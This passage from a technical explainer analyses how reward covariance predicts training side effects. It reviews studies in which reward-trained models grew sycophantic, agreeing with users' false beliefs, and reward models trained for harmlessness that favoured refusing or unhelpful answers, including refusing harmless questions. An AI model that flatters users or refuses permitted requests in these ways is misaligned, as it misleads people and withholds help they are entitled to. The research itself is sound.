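With 64 answers to one prompt, the standard error is 0.99/8, or about 0.12. The estimate will usually fall between −0.34 and +0.14, so 64 answers aren't enough to tell whether the covariance is positive or negative.

Eight answers to a single prompt give an even noisier estimate. The covariance from one prompt has a sampling variance of about (1 + ρ²)/(n − 1), which is 0.144 for n = 8, so the standard error is 0.38. Averaging over 500 prompts divides the standard error by √500, reducing it to 0.017. The estimate will then usually fall between −0.13 and −0.07.

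This calculation assumes that the true covariance is the same for every prompt. In practice, approval and honesty may conflict when a user holds a false belief but go together when a user asks for directions. If the true covariances have a standard deviation of τ across prompts, then for m prompts

standard error = √((τ² + average sampling variance) / m).

More answers per prompt reduce only the sampling variance, while more prompts reduce both terms. The table shows five ways of spending 4,000 answers.

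| Answers per prompt | Prompts | Standard error if τ = 0 | Standard error if τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| 8 | 500 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| 40 | 100 | 0.016 | 0.034 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.30 |

Four to eight answers per prompt is a good choice here. With eight answers and τ = 0.3, about 200 prompts are enough to distinguish a covariance of −0.1 from zero in four out of five attempts. Detecting a covariance of −0.05 would take four times as many prompts. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found that tests of reward models became more predictive with more answers per prompt, but notes that a fair comparison has to hold the total number of answers fixed.

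A developer can compute the standard error without knowing τ by dividing the standard deviation of the m covariances, one per prompt, by √m. This covers both sources of variation. For more complicated quantities, such as a correlation, one can *bootstrap* over prompts by repeatedly drawing m prompts from the sample with replacement, keeping each prompt's answers together, and recomputing the result to see how much it varies. Treating all 4,000 answers as independent would be a mistake, because answers that share a prompt can reduce the effective sample size by a factor of up to the number of answers per prompt (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026, *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*).

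They also warn that the variance of an estimated correlation can be several times larger for skewed yes-or-no scores than for normally distributed ones. Covariance is hardest to measure for rare behaviours. If 1% of answers flatter the user, a set of eight answers contains a flattering one only about 8% of the time, and the remaining sets give a covariance of exactly zero.

Shapira and colleagues got around this problem by instructing the model to produce both kinds of answer. For each prompt with a false belief, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to correct the user, then compared the average rewards of the two groups. This gives a precise estimate of the gap d, but the covariance, p × (1 − p) × d, also depends on p, the share of answers that agree without any instruction. In the balanced set, the covariance is 0.25 × d, about 25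 times as large as for a policy that agrees 1% of the time. The method also assumes that the instructed answers resemble natural ones. As Shapira and colleagues acknowledge, the instructions may have changed the style as well as the agreement, so part of the gap could exist because the reward model gives higher scores to an encouraging tone.

### When to report covariance and when correlation

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers and three rewards. The first two rewards are almost the same (correlation 0.976), while the third is only weakly related to either (0.11) but varies on a much larger scale. So the first reward's covariance with the third (0.1728) is slightly higher than its covariance with the second (0.1707).

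Both measures are correct, but they have different uses. If β is fixed and small, training on the third reward would raise the first about as much as training on the second would, so covariance gives the right forecast. But training on the third reward would move the policy much further. At an equal KL divergence, training on the second reward would raise the first about nine times as much as training on the third would, matching the ratio of the correlations. Correlation is therefore better for comparing reward models or for forecasts at a given KL divergence.

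GRPO falls in between, because it divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. The relevant quantity is the covariance of the watched value with the advantage, which for one prompt equals

correlation × SD(watched value).

The same calculation shows how much each part of a summed reward counts. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that the correlation between one reward and GRPO's advantage is

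(the reward's variance + its covariances with the other rewards) / (SD of the reward × SD of the sum).

For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, as in their simulation, this gives 0.20 and 0.98. The theorem assumes an unlimited number of answers per prompt. They note that the correlation in a real group of answers is an estimate that varies randomly from group to group. With only two answers, it is always 1 or −1, unless the two answers tie on one of the rewards.

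An average of per-prompt correlations can mislead, partly because it ignores scale. Suppose that on one prompt both scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of −1, and on another they have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of +0.5. The average correlation is −0.25, but the average covariance is +0.995. With a small fixed β, the watched value would rise. A better summary correlation divides the average covariance by the square root of the product of the average variances, which gives +0.50 here.

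If a reward model gives every answer to a prompt the same score, the correlation is undefined but the covariance is zero. Those prompts should count as zeros in the average, because training on that reward can't select among their answers. Leaving them out would exaggerate the forecast.

### When the average hides opposite signs

If the covariance is +0.3 on half of the prompts and −0.3 on the other half, the average is zero. That average correctly predicts little change in the overall score, but honesty would fall on half of the prompts, which might be the ones about medicine. Shapira and colleagues found a similar mix for agreement with false beliefs. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward, and on the rest the corrections did.

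However, counting the prompts with positive and negative estimates can exaggerate how mixed the true covariances are. If every prompt had a true covariance of −0.1, about 40% of estimates from eight answers each would still be positive, because the standard error of 0.38 is much larger than 0.1. Shapira and colleagues had much less of this noise because they used 64 answers of each kind. A developer with fewer answers could compare groups of prompts chosen in advance, such as medical questions or requests for feedback, or use half of each prompt's answers to sort the prompts into groups and the other half to measure the covariance. Using the same answers for both would make the groups look more different than they are.

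### Keeping the estimate current during training

GRPO already samples several answers to each prompt, so recomputing the covariance at every step requires only extra scoring, but a single step gives a rough estimate. Hu and colleagues used 64 prompts with eight answers each for coding, and 16 tasks with four answers each for agents that use software tools. If the scores had unit variance and τ were 0.3, the standard errors would be about 0.06 for coding and 0.17 for agents.

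The true covariance also changes during training. Hu and colleagues trained a model to write programs that run without errors and pass all tests. After about 100 steps, the share that ran stayed at 92–96%, while the share that passed rose from about 36% to 54%. A program can pass only if it runs, so the covariance equals the share that passes times the share that doesn't run. If 94% of programs ran on every prompt, the covariance would rise from 0.022 to 0.032 and the correlation from 0.19 to 0.27, even though the criteria for running and passing stayed the same.

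A running average can reduce the noise. In *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) update their covariance estimate a little with each batch and wait five steps before using it. They use only the rewards that apply to each task, since a mathematics answer, for example, has no score for writing quality.

Running averages respond slowly to changes in the correlation. Olaleye and colleagues gave each new batch a weight of 1%, which would eventually reduce the variance of the estimate by a factor of 199 if batches were independent and the true correlation stayed constant. But in one of their runs, the policy learned to give correct answers without the required format, and the correlation between the accuracy and format rewards fell from about 0.98 at step 10 to about 0.41 at step 50. Starting from 0.98,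 the running average couldn't have dropped below 0.55 before step 58 unless new batches had a negative correlation.

### Why near-duplicate rewards cause trouble

A developer with several reward models may want to know whether the rewards for approval and honesty conflict after controlling for answer length. This usually requires inverting the matrix of correlations between the rewards, and the inverse can be estimated much less precisely than the correlations.

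For two rewards with correlation ρ, the diagonal entries of the inverse are 1/(1 − ρ²). With 32 independent answers and ρ = 0.3, moving the estimate by one standard error in either direction changes this entry from 1.10 to 1.02 or 1.27. At ρ = 0.98, the standard error of the correlation is only 0.007, but the same shift changes the entry from 25 to 19 or 39. Two such rewards differ so little that the data contain almost no information about their separate effects. Two reward models trained on similar data can easily be this correlated, and they may also share errors.

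For more than two rewards, the danger sign is a small value of λ, the smallest *eigenvalue* of the correlation matrix. It is the least variance that any weighted sum of the standardized rewards can have when the squared weights add up to 1. For two positively correlated rewards, λ = 1 − ρ. Olaleye and colleagues study WAS-PO, a training method that adjusts the weights of K rewards using the inverse square root of this matrix. They prove that the mean squared error of the adjusted weights is at most

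c × K² × (sum of squared weights) / (4 × λ³ × (N − 1)),

where N is the number of answers and c allows for skewed scores and shared prompts. They set c to 4 without checking it for their rewards. Because λ appears cubed, halving it multiplies the bound by eight, and it would take about eight times as many answers to bring the bound back down.

In Olaleye and colleagues' experiment with three rewards, λ averaged 0.196. For one batch of 32 answers, the bound on the error is 51.7, while the squared size of the adjustment was only 0.251. With 128 answers, the bound would still be 12.6. The real error may be much smaller, since they describe this upper limit as loose. But the proof also requires every eigenvalue of the estimated matrix to stay above a fixed positive level, and one estimated correlation in their three- and four-reward runs reached 1.000, where the matrix has no inverse.

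The basic forecast avoids this problem because it uses each covariance directly. Adding a near-copy of the honesty score doesn't make the covariance between approval and honesty less certain. Developers who need the inverse can first merge the near-duplicates, as Olaleye and colleagues advise. They can also use *shrinkage*, which pulls the estimated correlations towards zero. In Olaleye and colleagues' runs with two rewards, shrinkage lowered the largest estimated correlation from 0.87 to 0.37. That makes the inverse much more stable but hides most of the overlap between the rewards.

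## Does covariance predict the growth of sycophancy?

Sycophancy is the most direct test of the covariance rule. When a user states a false factual belief, the answer that pleases the user differs from the honest one, and a grader can check which the model gave. Researchers have also examined each stage at which a reward for agreement could arise: the raters' comparisons, the reward models built from them, and the policies trained on those rewards.

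### Sorting prompts by the sign of the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from a public test set and added pressure in two ways. In the milder version, the user suggests a wrong answer. For example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In the other, the user responds to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

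They scored the 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers that a model had been instructed to write for each prompt. The scores came from three open reward models, trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The *reward gap* between the two groups of answers determines the sign of the covariance. It was positive, favouring agreement, on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, so the largest was no better than the smallest. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer.

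Next, they sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling to a different model, a version of Llama 3 trained on example answers but not yet with rewards. Choosing among more answers made the chosen answer agree with the false belief more often where the gap was positive and less often where it was negative.

Part of this result was nearly guaranteed, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers, and the best-of-N identity holds exactly for any policy. If the gap had been measured on the policy's own answers, only an unusual spread of rewards could have reversed the outcome. But the identity doesn't guarantee that a gap measured on answers one model was instructed to write will have the same sign when another model writes without those instructions. The informative finding is that the sign was the same, at least on average within each group.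 This means a developer can learn the sign for a behaviour that the policy rarely shows, although the size of the effect still depends on how rare the behaviour is.

The evidence from training is weaker. After PPO training, the same Llama model agreed with false beliefs more often than before. The appendix describes splitting this comparison by the sign of the gap, but the reported result combines all prompts, so we can't tell whether agreement rose where the gap was positive and fell where it was negative. The overall increase is also slightly unexpected under the covariance rule, since corrections scored higher on most prompts. The two findings are compatible if the positive gaps were larger, or if they occurred on prompts where the model sometimes agreed and sometimes corrected. Both versions of the model were public checkpoints, so the PPO training may have used a different reward model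 from the three that Shapira and colleagues measured.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Where does a positive gap come from? Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores equals the log-odds of a rater's choice, ln(P/(1 − P)). Take all *mixed pairs*, which consist of one agreeing and one correcting answer, and let P be the probability that a rater picks the agreeing one. Averaging over these pairs gives

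reward gap = average of ln(P / (1 − P)).

Shapira and colleagues prove that the two sides have the same sign if raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model fits them perfectly. Suppose raters pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time in every mixed pair. The gap is then ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If 30% of the base policy's answers agree, training with β = 1 raises this share to 34%. Training with β = 5 raises it to 54%, so a slight bias among raters can lead the policy to agree in most of its answers.

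How often agreement wins doesn't determine the sign, however. Suppose that nine tenths of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the rest are so gushing that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds is −0.09, and gentle training would reduce agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any win rate below 100%.

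Real raters don't follow the formula exactly. As a group, they may favour answer A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of scores can reproduce. A further theorem covers this case:

reward gap ≥ average log-odds − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

Here ε is the average difference between the raters' actual probabilities and those the reward model implies, and all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.02, the last term is 0.22. The theorem then guarantees a positive gap only if raters choose the agreeing answer more than about 56% of the time.

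Biases in real data may be no larger than that. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They had GPT-4 judge how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected the raters' choice. With the other features held equal, no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, but raters also favored truthful answers. These two effects oppose each other when the user is wrong, which would help explain why the reward gap is positive on some prompts and negative on others.

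Agreement is also often correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones in three preference datasets. Their measure is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more than the rejected one, minus the share in which it agreed less.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
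|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

The figure for invalid claims stands out in Chatbot Arena, where users rate answers to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes rewards more sycophantic, because people who share a misconception will like answers that confirm it. The table fits that conjecture, but the datasets differ in many other ways. The grading is also uncertain. Two language models used as graders agreed on which answer was more agreeable, or that neither was, in only 54–61% of pairs, although the overall margin was positive in every dataset under all three graders.

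Even if raters reward agreement only where it is right, a reward model may learn a general link between agreement and reward and apply it to false claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a reward model on the data to check it. A developer therefore can't determine the sign of the covariance from the raters' comparisons alone, and has to use the reward model to score answers to prompts that contain false beliefs.

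### One preference model, different outcomes

The sign of the covariance also depends on which answers the policy gives. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and scored different replies with the *preference model* (another name for a reward model) behind Anthropic's Claude 2. A persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than a correction that explained the mistake, though it still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The agreeing answers were strong because each was the best of 4,096 samples according to another preference model. With the same preference model and users, the covariance between agreement and reward could therefore be positive for a policy that corrects people curtly and negative for one that explains its corrections.

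Crowdworkers showed a similar pattern. Five people judged each pair without access to the internet. They tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

Sharma and colleagues then measured three kinds of sycophancy under two forms of optimization with the Claude 2 preference model.

| Kind | What the model does | Best-of-N, up to 32 answers | Reinforcement learning |
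|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Judges a text more favourably if the user likes it | Rose | Rose |
| Answer | Changes a factual answer to suit the user's belief | Fell | No reported rise |
| Mimicry | Repeats a user's mistake, such as naming the wrong poet | Fell | Rose |

Optimizing for human approval thus doesn't increase every kind of sycophancy, as a rule based on covariance would lead us to expect. Mimicry is harder to explain, because it fell under best-of-N sampling but rose during reinforcement learning, even though both used the same preference model. The best-of-N experiment started from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and selected among its answers to the test prompts. Reinforcement learning started from a different policy and used Claude 2's own training prompts, so any effect on the test prompts was indirect. A covariance measured in the best-of-N experiment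 would have wrongly suggested that reinforcement learning would reduce mimicry too. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

Another of their experiments separates the preference model's errors from the policy's failure to produce truthful answers. They told a model to be sycophantic and drew 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. An ideal preference model, which always ranks a truthful answer first, still returned a sycophantic answer for about 25% of the misconceptions, because none of the 4,096 answers was truthful. The Claude 2 preference model returned one for about 75%, so for roughly half of the misconceptions it ranked a sycophantic answer above a truthful one.

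### Training on rewards that favour agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closer to making a forecast before training. They started with 3,602 values found in real conversations with AI systems, such as empathy and courtesy, and looked for those that might reward sycophancy as a side effect. They gave a language model 20 scenarios, each with a sycophantic and an appropriate answer, and asked which answer someone who strongly prioritized a given value would choose. The share of sycophantic choices resembles the sign of a covariance, except that it comes from prewritten answers and an imagined judge. They selected 20 of the values for which this share was at least 85%.

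For each value, they wrote two scoring guides for an AI judge, one emphasizing the value and the other its opposite. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO under each of the 40 guides, then tested it on 3,328 messages containing doubtful claims. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was higher under the guide emphasizing the value than under its opposite in all 20 pairs. If the guides made no difference, the probability of this would be about one in a million. The rate averaged 39.9% under the guides emphasizing the values and 36.9% under their opposites, compared with 37.9% under a neutral guide. The gap grew steadily, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000.

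The direction of the change was easy to predict because the wording of the guides largely implied it. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided correcting users even when they were factually wrong, and the opposite guide rewarded answers that corrected them. With 20 randomly chosen values, the direction varied. Emphasizing self-expression increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasizing clinical precision reduced it. The selected values all scored similarly high in the screening, so the experiment also can't show whether a stronger link to sycophancy produces a larger change. But it does show that such a preference, when trained with GRPO, carries over to test prompts outside the training set, even when the guide never mentions sycophancy.

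### The GPT-4o update as a change of sign

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o reached all users on 25 April 2025. By 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback the next day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that it planned to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily in future.

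The longer account that OpenAI published on 2 May fits the covariance rule well. The main reward signal had been restraining sycophancy, while ratings from users can favour agreeable answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agreement has a covariance of −0.10 with the main reward and +0.15 with a reward based on users' ratings. If the ratings have 20% of the weight, the covariance with the combined reward is

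0.8 × (−0.10) + 0.2 × 0.15 = −0.05,

and training reduces agreement. At a weight of 40% the covariance is zero, and at 50% it is +0.025. Sycophancy can therefore start to grow although neither reward has changed.

OpenAI published no weights or scores, and the same update changed how the model used memory and recent data, so this remains an interpretation. Still, the rule helps explain why a trial with a small number of users gave no warning. Such trials measured, among other things, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just added to the reward. If those ratings rise when the model agrees with users, a more sycophantic model will look like an improvement.

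### Warmth training without a reward model

Sycophancy can also grow when there is no reward to measure. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They took 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping their meaning and factual accuracy. They then used the rewritten answers to train GPT-4o and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

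The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four tests. Their error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions, 4.9 points higher on trivia, and 7.4 points higher on average across the four tests. The difference grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness without stating a false belief.

Several checks support warmth as the cause. Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold style did about as well as the original models or better. Answer length explained little of the effect, and scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on a knowledge test. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it to be, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

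The reweighting formula doesn't apply here, because the training raised the probability of chosen examples instead of high-scoring samples. A developer could still score the original model's answers for warmth and accuracy and check whether the warmer ones were less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't do this, so their results don't show whether the covariance would have predicted the growth of sycophancy. The researchers suggest that models may have learned to associate warmth with less honesty from human conversations, or from raters who rewarded warmth over correctness. Either way, even training on examples that are both warm and accurate could strengthen the existing association. Methods that examine a model's internal activations, which a later section covers, might detect it more directly.

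### How much sycophancy is there to amplify?

The expected change also depends on how often a model already agrees with false beliefs. In 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.18% to 47.88%. If each model's rate were the same on every prompt, the factor p(1 − p) in the covariance would be about 140 times larger for the most sycophantic model than for the least.

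The rate of inappropriate agreement also depends on the conversation. Without any further training, placing a short profile of the user before the message raised it in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A covariance measured without such profiles could therefore be wrong for an assistant that remembers its users.

Other measurements also show large differences between models. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) found that the rate at which 17 models reversed their stance ranged from 5.3% of topics for Gemini-3-Flash to 55.7% for Mistral-7B. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant upward trend since 2024.

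These figures aren't comparable because the tests measure different things. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), for example, uses separate tests for abandoning a correct answer under pressure, repeating a user's opinion and protecting a user's self-image. Results from the first test are also hard to interpret because, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), it varies both the timing and the strength of the user's objection, and either could explain a difference.

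Agreement need not come at the expense of truth either. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.40 between sycophancy and untruthfulness in 8,830 judgments of Gemini models' answers. However, one AI judge gave both scores at once, and 94% of the answers had the best possible score for truthfulness. The paper also pooled answers to different prompts when calculating the correlation.

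### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If a positive covariance makes agreement grow, a developer could change the reward until it no longer does. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change that would work in the idealized form of training. Let m₁ be the average of exp(β × reward) over the agreeing answers to a prompt, and m₀ the same average over the correcting answers. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. Subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies the odds by a further exp(−βλ). The two effects cancel when

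λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀).

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy, the one trained with the penalty has the smallest KL divergence from the policy that training would produce without it. When β is small, λ is close to the reward gap, so the penalty removes the average bonus for agreeing.

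In the Great Wall example, three of the five answers don't correct the false belief. If all three count as agreement, training for approval with β = 0.2 raises their combined probability from 60% to 75%. A penalty of 3.39 on each of them keeps it at 60%, and average honesty falls from 5 to 4.92, compared with 4.36 without the penalty. Honesty still falls slightly because the penalty is the same for all three answers, so training still shifts probability among them toward the most flattering one.

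The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement. The second answer, which only remarks that many people believe the claim, neither endorses nor corrects it. If the detector counts it as non-agreement, the penalty drops to 2.46 and the probability of this evasive answer rises from 20% to 28%. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimization can exploit such errors. The developer must also know which users are mistaken, because the penalty should apply only to agreement with false beliefs. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt from a mistaken user would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single value for all of them. This keeps average agreement from rising, but agreement can still rise on individual prompts.

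They didn't train a model with this penalty. The nearest test is by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activations, to score how sycophantic an answer was, and subtracted a multiple of this score from the reward. They then asked OpenChat-3.5 for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the poem, and used the reward to choose among up to 32 answers. Choosing among more answers made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion with the original reward, and less with the penalized reward.

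The covariance rule predicts this reversal under a mild condition. Papadatos and Freedman set the penalty so that its standard deviation was 0.75 times that of the reward. If ρ is the correlation between the reward and the sycophancy score, the penalized reward's covariance with that score is

(ρ − 0.75) × SD(reward) × SD(sycophancy score),

which is negative unless ρ exceeds 0.75. The experiment still tested something that the algebra can't guarantee, because GPT-4 judged the feedback without using the probe's scores. Lowering those scores therefore did reduce the sycophancy that a separate judge could see. But they used only best-of-N sampling, so the result doesn't tell us whether training against the probe would produce sycophantic answers that the probe fails to detect.

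## Do helpfulness and harmlessness pull against each other?

The covariance between helpfulness and harmlessness has no fixed sign. It depends on the prompts, the answers the policy can produce, and the rules for scoring them. The two goals can conflict, since a model that does whatever users ask will also help with dangerous requests, while refusing every request would make it safe but useless.

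### Three kinds of prompt

Consider an ordinary question ("How long should I boil an egg?"), a dangerous request ("How do I get into my neighbour's Wi-Fi without being noticed?") and a harmless question that looks dangerous ("How do I kill a frozen Python process?"). Suppose that the policy answers a prompt with probability p and otherwise refuses. If answering instead of refusing changes helpfulness by a and harmlessness by b, the covariance is

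p × (1 − p) × a × b.

The table applies this to invented scores from 0 to 10.

| Prompt | p | a | b | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling an egg | 100% | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| The neighbour's Wi-Fi | 50% | 8 | −8 | −16 |
| The frozen process | 80% | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| The frozen process, if the harmlessness model reacts to the word "kill" | 80% | 8 | −4 | −5.1 |

The policy never refuses the egg question, so any covariance must come from differences between its answers. Those differences may well make the covariance positive, since an answer with the wrong cooking time is unhelpful and could also make someone ill. The covariance for the dangerous request is large and negative, but it would shrink to −0.6 if the policy complied just 1% of the time. For the question about the frozen process, helpfulness and harmlessness are compatible, so a negative covariance reflects an error in the harmlessness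 model. Training on that model's scores would teach the policy to refuse innocent questions.

Results from actual training also differ by type of prompt. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) fine-tuned open models using a reward model and a guard model, which flags unsafe answers. On benign prompts, helpfulness generally rose and harmfulness stayed about the same. On openly harmful prompts, the larger models became less harmful but also less helpful. On jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training, helpfulness rose and harmfulness fell.

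### The scoring rules and the available answers

A policy can do more with a dangerous request than comply or refuse. If asked how to break into a network, it can explain why that is illegal and suggest asking the neighbour or finding public Wi-Fi. Whether such an answer counts as helpful depends on the scoring guide. One in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) allows at most 2 points out of 10 for helpfulness if the answer refuses, withholds or redirects. Harmlessness scores also depend on the guide. The one for *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) gives a bare refusal 0 on a scale from −3 to 3 and reserves the higher scores for refusals that offer reasons or guidance.

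The next table gives invented scores under strict rules, which give no credit for explanations or alternatives, and under broad rules, which do.

| Answer | Helpfulness, strict | Harmlessness, strict | Helpfulness, broad | Harmlessness, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Refusal with reasons and legal alternatives | 1 | 9 | 6 | 9 |

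A policy that gives full instructions half the time and a bare refusal the other half has a covariance of −16 under the strict rules and −8 under the broad ones. A second policy, which gives full instructions 10% of the time and each kind of refusal 45% of the time, has a covariance of −5.8 under the strict rules but +1.5 under the broad ones. If only one of the two strict rules became broad, its covariance would still be about −4. In this example, the sign changes only when the policy produces the better kind of refusal and that refusal earns credit on both scores.

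Harm scores can also vary among harmless answers. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that a harm score trained on pairwise comparisons has to rank one of two harmless answers as worse. For the egg question, such a score might differ between answers for no good reason, and its covariance with helpfulness could then be positive or negative.

### Preference models that reverse each other

The classic evidence for a conflict comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with various tasks and chose the better of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful answer. Preference models trained on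 only one set did much worse than chance on the other, meaning that they usually ranked that set's paired answers in the wrong order.

The conflict was weaker in larger models. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight of the harmlessness comparisons from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a preference model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggest that a preference model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons may in effect classify the request first and then score the answer based on that classification, and that larger models do this better. If so, part of the apparent conflict between the values arose because models failed to distinguish the kinds of request.

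The way Bai and colleagues collected their data also limited what the models could learn. Early in the project, many trained policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A reply such as "I can't answer that" probably scored very well on harmlessness. Because crowdworkers had always picked the more harmful answer, the models could learn from the data what to avoid, but not what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. The researchers would have preferred a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. The later models, trained for both values, were very helpful and much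 less harmful than models trained for helpfulness alone.

Tanwar and Atanasova examined the conflict more closely in 2026, using the same public data. They trained 54 small reward models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, a third on helpfulness comparisons, a third on harmlessness comparisons and a third on both. The table shows how often each group scored the right answer higher in benchmark pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The last row uses XSTest, a test for exaggerated caution.

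| Kind of prompt | Trained for helpfulness | Trained for harmlessness | Trained for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction (AlpacaEval, hard) | 95.6% | 15.9% | 94.2% |
| Dangerous request that the model should refuse | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Harmless question that looks dangerous | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

The models trained for harmlessness did far worse than chance even on ordinary instructions, where the values hardly conflict. They seem to have learned a general preference for the less forthcoming answer. This preference could also explain why they beat the models trained for helpfulness, in one case by 74% to 23%, on several tests in which a polished but wrong answer competes with a correct one. A model that usually prefers whatever looks less helpful would do well when the helpful-looking answer is wrong. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes reward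 models more robust to deception, but a general preference for less forthcoming answers is a simpler explanation.

They also calculated *retention*, which is how often the model trained for both values was right when at least one of the two specialized models was. Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. The standard is demanding, so these figures don't necessarily mean a heavy loss. When the two specialized models almost always disagree about a pair, one of them is almost always right, so retention is nearly the same as ordinary accuracy. On dangerous requests, for example, retention was 0.43 and accuracy was 42%. Training on both values preserved simple behaviours well, with a retention of 0.96 on the hard AlpacaEval pairs and 0.87 on refusing offensive requests.

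To find the cause, Tanwar and Atanasova identified the neurons that were most active on each value's data. The sets from the two specialized models overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for randomly chosen neurons. In the models trained for both values, switching off the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one value lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

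They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialized model into the model trained for both, and checked whether the two substitutions changed its accuracy in the same direction (+1) or in opposite directions (−1). The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was close to zero. A single reward model therefore appears to use the same neurons for incompatible purposes, at least for harmlessness.

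A developer needs separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness to measure their covariance, and separate ratings can also be more reliable. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately, but 61.7% of the time when they gave a single overall preference.

### Correlations across reward models and datasets

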